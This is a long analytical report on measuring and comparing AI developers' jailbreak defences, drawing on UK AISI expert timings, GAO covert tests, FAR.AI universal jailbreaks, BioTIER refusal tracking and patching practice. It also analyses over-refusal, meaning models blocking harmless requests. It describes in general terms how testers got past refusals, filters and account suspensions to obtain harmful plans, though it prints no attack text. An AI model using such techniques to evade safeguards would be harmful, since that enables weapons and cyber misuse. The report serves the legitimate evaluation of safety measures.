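A gap of tenfold or more would appear by chance 18% of the time, and a gap of 40-fold or more about 5%. Real searches are less regular than this, because experts can start with attacks they already know. Still, a tenfold gap between two companies' models is weak evidence if it comes from a single search on each. The institute has more evidence than these few pairs, and it reports that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break.

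### What expert time measures

The testers' access affects how long they need to find a jailbreak. UK AISI works through an API and sometimes receives a model before release, or with different safeguards from the public version. According to OpenAI, it had far more access for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks conversations, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts as they arrived. A real attacker sees none of this and would probably need longer. If one company gives this much access and another gives only an ordinary account, the first company's model will tend to look easier to break.

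The institute also uses different endpoints for its timings. For the two systems released six months apart, timing ended when an attack produced a high rate of compliance with requests that the developer had trained the model to refuse. UK AISI warns that this rate doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. In its comparisons between companies, harms and types of access, the answers also had to be nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. The institute gives no exact threshold for either endpoint, so another team could not time its own experts to the same point.

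The team's methods change over time. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team comes up with more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Suppose that building such a tool takes 200 hours and the tool then breaks each of five models in 2 hours. Counting only the final search gives 2 hours per model, while spreading the building time over the five models gives 42 hours each. If one of those models had taken 8 hours to break by hand a year earlier, its recorded time would fall by three quarters under the first method, even though its defences had not changed.

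Newer models face more skilled attackers, which makes them look weaker than they otherwise would, so on this count the 40-fold rise may understate the progress in defences. The order of testing also matters, because attackers learn as they test. A team that spends 7 hours developing a jailbreak for one company's model can try it on the next company's model within minutes. If it works, the second company looks far behind, but testing the models in the opposite order might have reversed the result. Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

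The time experts take to develop a jailbreak doesn't show how long a novice would need. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a jailbreak like the one that took its experts 7 hours. But a novice may be able to copy a published jailbreak in minutes.

### Hours for biology, minutes for other harms

The longest times all come from biological misuse, which UK AISI describes as one of the most heavily defended areas. It says that developers may design a safeguard, such as an additional monitoring model, for a single category of harm and leave the others exposed. Like Gleave, UK AISI thinks that a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to protect. Coverage was uneven even within a category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

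The choice of topic can affect results more than the choice of company. On a single model, the institute's experts needed about 30 times as long to jailbreak it for biological misuse as for other harms. The time they needed for biological misuse differed between two companies' models by a factor of only about ten. A tester who used biological requests for one company and general harmful requests for another could easily rank the companies in the wrong order.

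The institute's experts also broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as the hosted models of less well-defended companies. This reflects badly on those companies, because they got little protection from the advantages of hosting.

### Named results for OpenAI's models

OpenAI has published some of the institute's findings in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its new models. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute could not verify that the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

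UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made fixes in response. OpenAI reported that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours, and that these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

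FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol does not contradict this. FAR.AI used static attacks after OpenAI's pre-launch fixes, while the institute's experts could adapt their attacks to how the defences responded. A comparison with Claude Fable 5 would need an equivalent result from the same experts.

Anthropic would be more likely than the institute to publish such a result, as OpenAI did in its own documents, so the institute's silence should not count for or against Claude. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini, but gives no times for those two.

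The six hours for GPT-5.5 are much closer to the earlier times for biological misuse than to the ten minutes for other harms. This suggests OpenAI had extended serious protection to cyber misuse by 2026. The evidence is limited, however, because the models and the attackers' tools differ, and Davies doesn't say whether cyber was among the topics that took ten minutes.

### The GAO's covert tests

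In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested AI products without the companies' help and obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the platforms gave information for a mass-casualty bombing, and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), became public on 18 November 2026.

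Each plan took less than 12 hours. In every case, the investigators triggered safeguards such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, and got around them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The GAO notes that the information was not new, but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

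These results can't be used to rank the companies. The GAO labels the platforms A to D without revealing which company is behind each letter. ABC News, in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), reported that the investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of the two scenarios and ran the experiment once per platform.

Publishing the names would not solve the problem, because only two of the six possible pairs among the four platforms shared a scenario. In the other four pairs, any difference could come from the scenario instead of the company. Random assignment keeps investigators from deliberately giving one company an easier scenario, but it can't balance difficulty when each platform gets only one.

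Even the platforms that shared a scenario would be tied on the published results, since all four produced a plan in under 12 hours, though one might have taken 20 minutes and another 11 hours. The GAO cautions that the time could vary with factors such as the topic and the user's experience.

The tests are more useful as evidence about the whole group. The GAO's investigators faced the same safeguards as other users, including account suspensions, which FAR.AI left out. Their success with common techniques suggests an attacker would not need the institute's expertise, at least for these two topics.

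Claude and ChatGPT failed the GAO's test, even though Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did best in FAR.AI's. But the GAO needed only one usable plan, obtained by any method, while FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks. Both companies had also released newer models by the time FAR.AI ran its test. All four companies told the GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News.

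### Names, methods and independence

Government bodies have good reasons to hold back details. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and the GAO redacted specific results and model information to prevent misuse. UK AISI also has no regulatory power, so it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. A developer might withdraw that access after being named beside an embarrassing result. The institute says its Trends Report is intended to show broad developments, not to compare developers.

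This secrecy makes it hard to check the institute's most relevant claim about investment. Like Davies, UK AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort and resources companies put into their defences, and to which systems they choose to give the most advanced safeguards. Its staff are well placed to judge because they worked on those defences with the developers. But the report contains no spending or staffing figures to compare with the jailbreak times, and The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained. The claim therefore rests on the staff's informed judgement, and outsiders can't test whether the company whose model was jailbroken in 30 minutes spent less than the one whose model lasted five hours.

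The second part of the explanation also weakens any inference about a whole company. A developer may have a strong defence and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak, because it kept that defence for another product.

The institute has some ties to the industry it tests. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Several of its staff came from AI companies. These ties are much weaker than a testing firm's dependence on its customers, but the institute still needs the developers' goodwill.

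Governments sometimes name the models they assess. In a joint 2026 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before release, and OpenAI's system card includes CAISI's findings on the model's cyber capability. Such results help show how much harm a jailbreak might enable, but they don't measure how hard the jailbreak is to find.

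### Whether cooperation improves a developer's result

UK AISI tests models before and after release and shares its findings with their developers. It reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and helped fix critical ones. A developer that takes part could therefore gain the same kind of advantage in later tests as the companies that had already worked with FAR.AI.

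Suppose two companies, F and G, have equally good defences, and the institute knows ten attacks that work on both. It tests only F's model before release and reports the ten attacks to F, which blocks them. When the institute later tests both released models, one of the ten breaks G's within minutes, but the institute needs hours to find a new attack that breaks F's. F's model is safer against those ten attacks and similar ones, but a team with a different set of attacks might break both models equally fast.

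OpenAI's experience suggests that this advantage can be small when the same team keeps attacking. The institute found more universal jailbreaks after each round of repairs to GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. But the institute was also learning about the system as it tested, so the repairs may have helped more against attackers new to the system.

Cooperation can also make a company look worse. The inside information that OpenAI gave the institute probably shortened the search, and OpenAI then published the unflattering result. A company that refused to take part would have no such result to publish. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 also applies to its safeguards before OpenAI's last updates, and the institute could not check the updated version.

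In a fairer comparison, one team would attack the released products during the same few weeks, with equal access and without warning the developers. The GAO's covert approach would suit this well if investigators gave every platform the same tasks, repeated them and recorded the exact times. The comparison would still favour companies that had fixed similar attacks earlier, but their users would benefit from those fixes too.

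Taking part in these tests requires some investment. OpenAI's staff had to set up special access, reproduce the jailbreaks and change the safeguards over several rounds before a launch. But the British government pays the institute's testers, so a developer gets expert help for less than it would cost to buy. A company might also cooperate to build goodwill with governments considering rules for AI. Cooperation is therefore better evidence of some spending on safeguards than of a company putting safety ahead of its other goals.

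How a company responds to bad results is more revealing. OpenAI worked on every specific jailbreak that the institute reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, then released the model although the institute expected to find more. OpenAI argues that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that the aim is to make them slow and difficult to find. This is reasonable, since waiting for a model that nobody could jailbreak might mean never releasing one. But the institute often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak, which may be too easy even allowing for the institute's privileged access.

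Cooperation with government testing will also distinguish companies less as more of them take part. Rozen and Godoy reported in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the US government had expanded its programme for testing unreleased models to include Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

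## Repeated tests that show the effect of model age and patching

A developer can change the safeguards on a hosted model at any time after release, often without changing the model's name, so the result of a comparison depends partly on the day of the test. When researchers test one model twice with the same requests, settings and grader, any difference beyond random variation should come from something the developer changed in between, unless the test itself has changed.

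A model can change while keeping the same name. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT users in August 2026, people using its coding tool Codex stayed on the July version, so two different models had the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, so its tables are useful for comparing the models now on sale but don't show how the older ones have changed since launch.

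### Four models tested in May and again in July

The best public evidence of changes after release comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models with 398 hazardous biology requests, which 15 specialists had written by hand. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous topics. The other 149 concern dual-use research, which SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to ask about but the general public should not. (The benchmark also contains harmless requests, to catch over-refusal.)

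The team sent each request ten times. An API-level block counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the answer contained the substance of what the user asked for. On 2 July 2026 the team repeated the test on one leading model from each of four developers.

The scores measure what a model refuses when given plain, single-turn requests in English, without jailbreaks. Marshall and colleagues warn that a model with a high score could still fail against a targeted jailbreak or in a long conversation.

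| Model | First test | Refused at first | Refused on 2 July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 May | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |

Chance can't explain the three large changes. Each score is based on 3,980 answers, so if the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between two runs is at most about 1.1 points. Grader drift is also an unlikely cause, because the scores moved in both directions while the answers to harmless requests hardly changed.

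Gemini's rise came from API-level blocks, which made up almost all of its refusals in July. In May, every refusal had come from the model itself. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) attributes the change to a new or stricter filter around the model. Such a filter presumably acts before the model can refuse, so the July test provides little evidence about whether Google also retrained the model.

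These changes reversed the ranking of OpenAI and Google. GPT-5.5's refusal rate was 21.7 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in May and 21.2 points lower in July. Someone who used only the May test would have concluded that OpenAI was more cautious than Google about biology, and someone who used only the July test would have concluded the opposite.

Claude's steady results are weaker evidence than they look. Its two tests were only 35 days apart, compared with 51 or 52 days for the others, and Claude already refused 95% of requests, so it had little room to improve. However, it did not get worse, although it had plenty of room to do so.

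The full ranking of 52 models has the same problem with dates, because the first tests ran from 6 April to 24 June. If a model's score can change by 28 points in under eight weeks, a 10-point gap between a model tested in April and one tested in June may reflect only the difference in test dates. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no part in its design or analysis.

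### Changes in both directions at one company

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Between early October and early November 2026, the share of hazardous requests that Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced the fall to fewer API-level blocks. Most of the other models it tracked changed little over that month, so large shifts like those between May and July do not happen every month.

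Another Grok model improved after release. LatchBio, which makes software for biology research, tested Grok 4.6 on tasks that conceal a biological hazard, for example behind a harmless cover story or a mislabelled file. The version available at the time did much better than earlier versions with the same name when refusing disguised tasks and completing routine ones were considered together. Nearly all the refusals came from the model itself, whereas Google's improvement came from a filter. The disguised tasks are closer to jailbreaks than SecureBio's plain requests are, but LatchBio's account gives no scores for the earlier versions, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

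By these measures, SpaceXAI's safeguards became looser on Grok 4.20, stronger on Grok 4.6 and looser again on Grok 4.7. The company says on its xAI website that monitoring after release feeds into continuous calibration. That calibration could mean correcting a filter that blocked too many legitimate users, and Grok 4.7 did answer slightly more harmless requests after the change. It could also mean saving money or giving in to complaints. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the company made a careful correction or lost interest in safety.

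### How a May test of Gemini might have come out

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026, the same week as SecureBio's second test. Google's biology filter was running by then, since it blocked 97.2% of the technical biology requests that FAR.AI sent without a jailbreak. SecureBio had seen no API-level blocks from Gemini on 11 May, so Google seems to have switched on the filter in the seven weeks before FAR.AI's test.

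Nobody ran FAR.AI's attacks in May, so we can only infer how they would have performed. Random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in all four domains where API-level blocks were rare or absent, and none in biology, where blocking was almost complete. Without the filter, some attacks would probably have been universal in biology too. The main reason for doubt is that Google may have trained the model itself more thoroughly on biology than on other topics, in which case the attacks might have failed even in May.

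Gemini would probably have ranked the same. Even its total number of universal jailbreaks might have changed little, because Timm and colleagues counted each attack only once, however many domains it worked in. But the four companies would probably no longer have looked equal in biology, and readers would have had much less reason to think Google had worked seriously on that domain.

Google may have been working on the filter in May, since a filter takes time to build and test. A company gets no credit in a comparison for a safeguard it has largely paid for but not yet switched on, even though it would get full credit if the testing happened a few weeks later.

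The two tests from that week also differ on which company's model was stricter. GPT-5.5 refused 52.3% of SecureBio's plain requests, compared with Gemini's 73.5%. Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain and hundreds for Gemini outside biology. SecureBio's set includes dual-use research that OpenAI may be willing to discuss, so GPT-5.5's lower score probably reflects what OpenAI chooses to allow more than how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks.

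Scores under attack can also rise while plain refusals fall. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which the security company revises monthly, GPT-5.5's security score rose from 65.35 to 78.47 between June and July 2026. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 is a useful control because its downloaded weights stay fixed. Its score also rose, from 77.58 to 81.13, so F5's test may have changed. If changes in the test raised both scores equally, they account for 3.55 of GPT-5.5's 13.12 points, leaving about 9.6 points for changes that OpenAI made. This assumption is rough, since a new set of attacks could easily work better against one model than the other.

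### Older defences and older attacks

An older model may lack defences that its developer built later, which makes it easier to jailbreak. But the developer has also had more time to learn about public attacks and block them, so those attacks are less likely to work on it.

Missing defences don't easily explain Gemini's poor performance in FAR.AI's test, because two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted FAR.AI's attacks when the team tested them in the same week as Gemini. This check is limited, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was older still. Google released it in February 2026, while GPT-5.5 came out in April and Claude Opus 4.8 in May.

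A stronger argument against age as an excuse is that the defences existed before Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, nine months before Google released its model. Google had time to see that such defences worked, even if nine months was too short to build equally good ones.

A hosted model and its safeguards can also differ in age. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's decision about which model to protect more strictly mattered far more than the models' age. Anthropic released the two together. Marshall and colleagues tested them eleven months later and found that Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the hazardous requests, while Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1%. They attribute the difference to the stricter protections that Anthropic reserves for its most capable models.

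Google's older models also refused far fewer of the hazardous requests than its newer ones. In spring 2026, its Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9–12%, while its Gemini 3 models refused roughly 45–54%. Google still hosted the older models, so it could have put a filter in front of them as well, but it may reasonably have judged them too weak to be worth filtering.

Suppose that 30 of 100 public jailbreaks work on any new model, and that two companies each block five of those 30 a month. A tester who tries all 100 on the same day finds that five work on a five-month-old model and 30 work on a brand-new one. The older model looks six times as strong, though both companies have worked equally fast. The tester could instead compare the models at the same age, such as one month after release, but the results would then describe the products on different dates.

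FAR.AI rewrote known prompts instead of copying them, so its results should depend less on patching than those of a test that reuses old prompts exactly. Developers can also carry patches over to their next model, although the invented example assumes that the newer model starts with none. If a developer doesn't carry them over, old attacks will still work on the new model.

### A jailbreak that still worked on the next DeepSeek model

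In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak that someone had written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. *Security Stress Test* reports that the jailbreak worked unchanged on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of the attacker's time. Two attacks of other kinds took FAR.AI longer, about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

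DeepSeek-V4-Pro had refused every harmful request that FAR.AI made directly, so plain requests didn't reveal the weakness, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

FAR.AI ran every attack through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a filter at any time, so the difficulty of patching open weights doesn't explain this result. Blocking the exact wording of one widely shared prompt is about the easiest patch a developer can make, although attackers could soon have reworded the prompt.

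Some jailbreaks carry over between related models even when the developer hasn't been neglectful. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that when two models were trained with the same recipe, a prompt that reliably broke one (at least nine times in ten) also reliably broke the other 61% of the time. The rate fell most when the two models had different base models (the version a developer starts from before teaching it to follow instructions and refuse). So a weakness shared by two generations of DeepSeek is not surprising in itself.

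This result counts against DeepSeek because a quick check would have revealed the weakness. Testing the new model against public jailbreaks for the previous one would have shown this attack succeeding every time. DeepSeek either didn't run that check, ran it and released the model anyway, or tried a fix that failed. None of these suggests much investment in resisting this kind of attack, though the result is little evidence of what DeepSeek spent on other safety work.

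### Reporting a jailbreak and waiting for the fix

Developers can only patch attacks they know about, and outsiders often have no good way to report new ones. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any definite route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Both run bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the company grades each submission by criteria they can't see. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed.

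Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe an attack method or track a report. SpaceXAI asks people to send reports by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

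Both writers have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper is describing his own unanswered report. But a company's published rules are easy to check, and an automated reply to evidence of that kind is hard to defend. SpaceXAI may still have fixed the flaw without answering the person who reported it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also encourage silence, because a record of known dangers could later help someone prove negligence.

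External pressure seems to affect how open a company is. After the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of that model, without payment and without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic didn't offer the same terms for jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons, which are at least as dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that pressure explains the difference, rather than the severity of the risk.

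No developer regularly publishes how long it takes to fix a reported jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to collect these times for each model, as similar bodies have long done for software flaws. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and retests, but it doesn't say how long this takes.

The Fable 5 case comes closest to a measured patching time. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the US government issued its export-control order on 12 June and lifted it on 30 June. The law firm Steptoe reports that the US Commerce Department's AI lab tested Anthropic's new filter. The 18 days include negotiations as well as engineering, and they are counted from the order rather than from the first report of the jailbreak. Anthropic also had an unusually strong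 reason to hurry because its newest model was off the market. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast Anthropic would fix a jailbreak that a researcher reported privately.

### Whether fast patching distorts a comparison

Patching can distort measurements of how well a company designs its safeguards, because a weak design can pass a test of known attacks if the developer has blocked each one.

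Fast patching is some evidence of safety investment, because it takes staff all year round. OpenAI also searches for jailbreaks before anyone reports them. It used computing power equal to more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a widely used AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. A company that patches what it finds this way deserves more credit than one that waits for outsiders to report jailbreaks.

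The strength of a patch as evidence therefore depends heavily on its circumstances. Fixing a privately reported jailbreak within days, with no publicity or regulator involved, would be good evidence that a company takes the problem seriously. A fix made after a government has taken the model off the market is much weaker evidence, because almost any company would make one. Popular models may also get patches faster because more people attack them and post the results.

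A higher score on a repeated test is least impressive when the developer has trained its model on the benchmark's exact requests, because this can raise the score without making the model much safer. SecureBio lets developers use BioTIER before releasing a model, so this could happen, and SecureBio has kept a set of requests unpublished to detect it. If a model refuses far more of the shared requests than of the hidden ones, the developer has probably trained it to recognise the benchmark.

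### Telling a narrow patch from a general repair

A tester can do the same for jailbreaks by running the reported attack before and after the fix, along with new attacks that use the same idea in different words. *Rapid Response* (2024) did this for several quick fixes, each built from a few examples of an attack. All of them reduced the success of both the original attack and unseen variants, but some were much more effective than others. Fixes that searched for fixed text patterns, or for close similarity to known attacks, lost more of their effect on the variants than fixes that retrained a classifier on the examples or showed them to it.

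A simple ratio expresses the difference:

generality = fall in success rate on variants / fall in success rate on the reported attack

Suppose the reported attack and its variants each work on 80% of requests before the fix, and the reported attack never works afterwards. If the variants still work on 70%, the ratio of the variants' drop to the reported attack's drop is 10/80, or about 0.13, and the developer has blocked little more than one prompt. If the variants work on only 10%, the ratio is 70/80, or about 0.88, and the fix covers most of the underlying weakness. The tester should also send harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything would score 1.

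OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6 Sol before launch probably fell in between, because the UK's AI Security Institute still expected to find jailbreaks similar to the ones OpenAI had fixed. The institute didn't publish success rates for variants, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio.

FAR.AI could measure the effect of any patching by Google with its existing method. It gave the companies its full report before publication, so Google has had the chance to block the 18 random attacks that were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI could rerun those 18 and also test 1,000 new attacks from its pool. If the old attacks fail but about 18 of the new ones are universal, Google has patched only the examples it received. If none of the new attacks is universal, the share of universal attacks in the pool has very likely fallen from around 1.8% to below 0.3%, which would require a fix that also blocks attacks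 Google wasn't shown.

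## Tests that pair harmful with harmless requests and reveal product policy

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Less extreme over-refusal can also make one developer's model look better defended than another's, because a tester who sends only harmful requests can't see whether the model refuses harmless ones too. Paired tests add harmless requests on similar topics, so they also measure over-refusal.

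### Caution and discrimination

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to each of two hypothetical models, H and K.

| | Model H | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 | 40 |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 5% |
| Youden's J | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. It is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. A ranking by attack success rate would rank H and K equally, although H is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

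The difference grows in real use, where most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the models behave as they did in the test, then out of 100,000 requests, each model stops 95 of the 100 harmful ones. But H also refuses about 5,000 harmless requests, and K refuses about 40,000.

A developer can lower the attack success rate without getting any better at recognising harm. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones, and the developer adds a filter that randomly blocks half of the requests the model would have answered. Attack success falls from 20% to 10%, but over-refusal rises from 4% to 52% and J falls from 0.76 to 0.38. No company would sell such a product, but lowering a real classifier's blocking threshold has a milder form of the same effect, since it blocks more harmful requests and more harmless ones.

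Over-refusal is hard to interpret as evidence of safety investment, which includes the usefulness a developer gives up. K's developer gives up more usefulness than H's and gets no extra protection in this test. K's developer may be willing to give up a lot of usefulness for safety, or it may have chosen a broad filter to avoid the work of building a precise one.

Strictness also seems to carry over from one benchmark to another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the variance between models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A model may therefore do well on several benchmarks because it is generally strict, which would make agreement between those benchmarks weaker evidence than it looks.

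Some over-refusal may still help against jailbreaks. Many attacks disguise harmful requests as harmless ones, so a filter that also blocks borderline but harmless requests can catch more of these attacks. Part of Claude Fable 5's perfect result in FAR.AI's test may come from such over-refusal, but the test can't measure how much because all 360 requests were harmful.

A tester could find out whether a model is refusing the disguise itself by putting harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. Refusing anything written in an encoding would block one family of attacks and inconvenience few people, while refusing anything framed as fiction would block another family but leave the model of little use to novelists.

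### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that scores how models respond to both harmful and harmless requests. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five evaluations, covering 56 models. Four come from the public benchmarks FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which is the most directly relevant to jailbreaks because it tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

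Two public benchmarks include both harmful and harmless prompts. According to Marshall and colleagues, FORTRESS matches adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and other crimes with harmless counterparts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes one set of toxic prompts and another of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered:

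score = w × harmful refused + (1 − w) × harmless answered

Artificial Analysis gives refusals the larger weight, so w is above one half, because the harms it covers are severe. With an illustrative w of two thirds, model H would score 95 and model K about 83. A model that refused everything would score 67, and one that answered everything would score 33. The pairing therefore penalises refusing everything, but less than answering everything.

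The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This makes the index fairer than Cisco's test, which counted profanity, for comparing companies with different content rules. But it also means the index can't show how a developer handles most disputed cases, where product policies differ most.

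Artificial Analysis separates API-level blocks from the model's own refusals. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This setup realistically reflects what a determined attacker would face, but a company that uses an open model behind a good classifier would get more protection than the score suggests.

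The gap between open and closed models can be large even without elaborate attacks. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report a test in which the data company Scale AI sent models 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The best-known open-weight models did badly, with the leading one giving a violating answer to 44% of the requests. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. The researchers also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, since most people who ask a model for security help are defending a system.

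Many of the index's partners have a commercial interest in the subject. Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a risk taxonomy that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organisations. NVIDIA, AI21 and Reflection develop models, while Cisco, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer sell security products. Industry partners also shaped what the index tests by identifying the harms of most concern. However, the design shows no obvious favouritism, and running open-weight models without classifiers probably lowers the scores of NVIDIA's Nemotron models.

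### BioTIER's harmless prompts

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, whose 398 hazardous requests showed how refusals change after release, also has 144 harmless prompts. Some concern ordinary biology. Others test whether a model can recognise safe requests about risky subjects, such as virology and biosafety, by asking for general or widely known information.

Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the models that refused the most hazardous requests. These are the results from the first round of tests:

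| Model | Hazardous requests refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | about 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | about 98–100% |

General caution explains only a small part of Anthropic's lead in refusing hazardous requests. Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate was about 49 percentage points higher than Gemini's on hazardous requests, but only about 9 to 14 points higher on harmless ones. Most of the harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were borderline, which suggests misjudged boundaries more than a general refusal to discuss biology.

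SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that a model can become safer without over-refusing. When Google's new filter raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals by 28 points, its results on harmless prompts changed by no more than about 2 points. Such an improvement is easier for a model that starts out refusing 45.5% of hazardous requests than for one already refusing 95%, because the remaining hazardous requests are probably the hardest to tell from harmless ones.

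A developer can substantially reduce over-refusal, as a later Claude model shows. According to SecureBio, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later. Its refusal rate for hazardous requests stayed near 99%. The change came from fewer API-level blocks, and Anthropic has said that it continued to reduce false positives in its safety classifiers.

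Anthropic apparently hadn't needed to block the harmless requests it later unblocked in order to stop undisguised hazardous ones. Blocking them may have given some protection against disguised requests, which BioTIER doesn't test. A test of harmful requests alone would have shown no change, even though users would have found the November product much more useful for biology.

Even after the improvement, Opus 5.5 refused 43.3% of the harmless prompts. Grok 4.7 answered about 98% of them but refused only about 80% of the hazardous requests. Which model looks better depends on how much weight a tester puts on refusals. Applying the Safety Index's type of formula to these BioTIER results gives:

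| Weight on refusing hazardous requests | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.9 | 89.0 |
| 67% | 84.9 | 86.0 |
| 75% | 88.4 | 84.5 |

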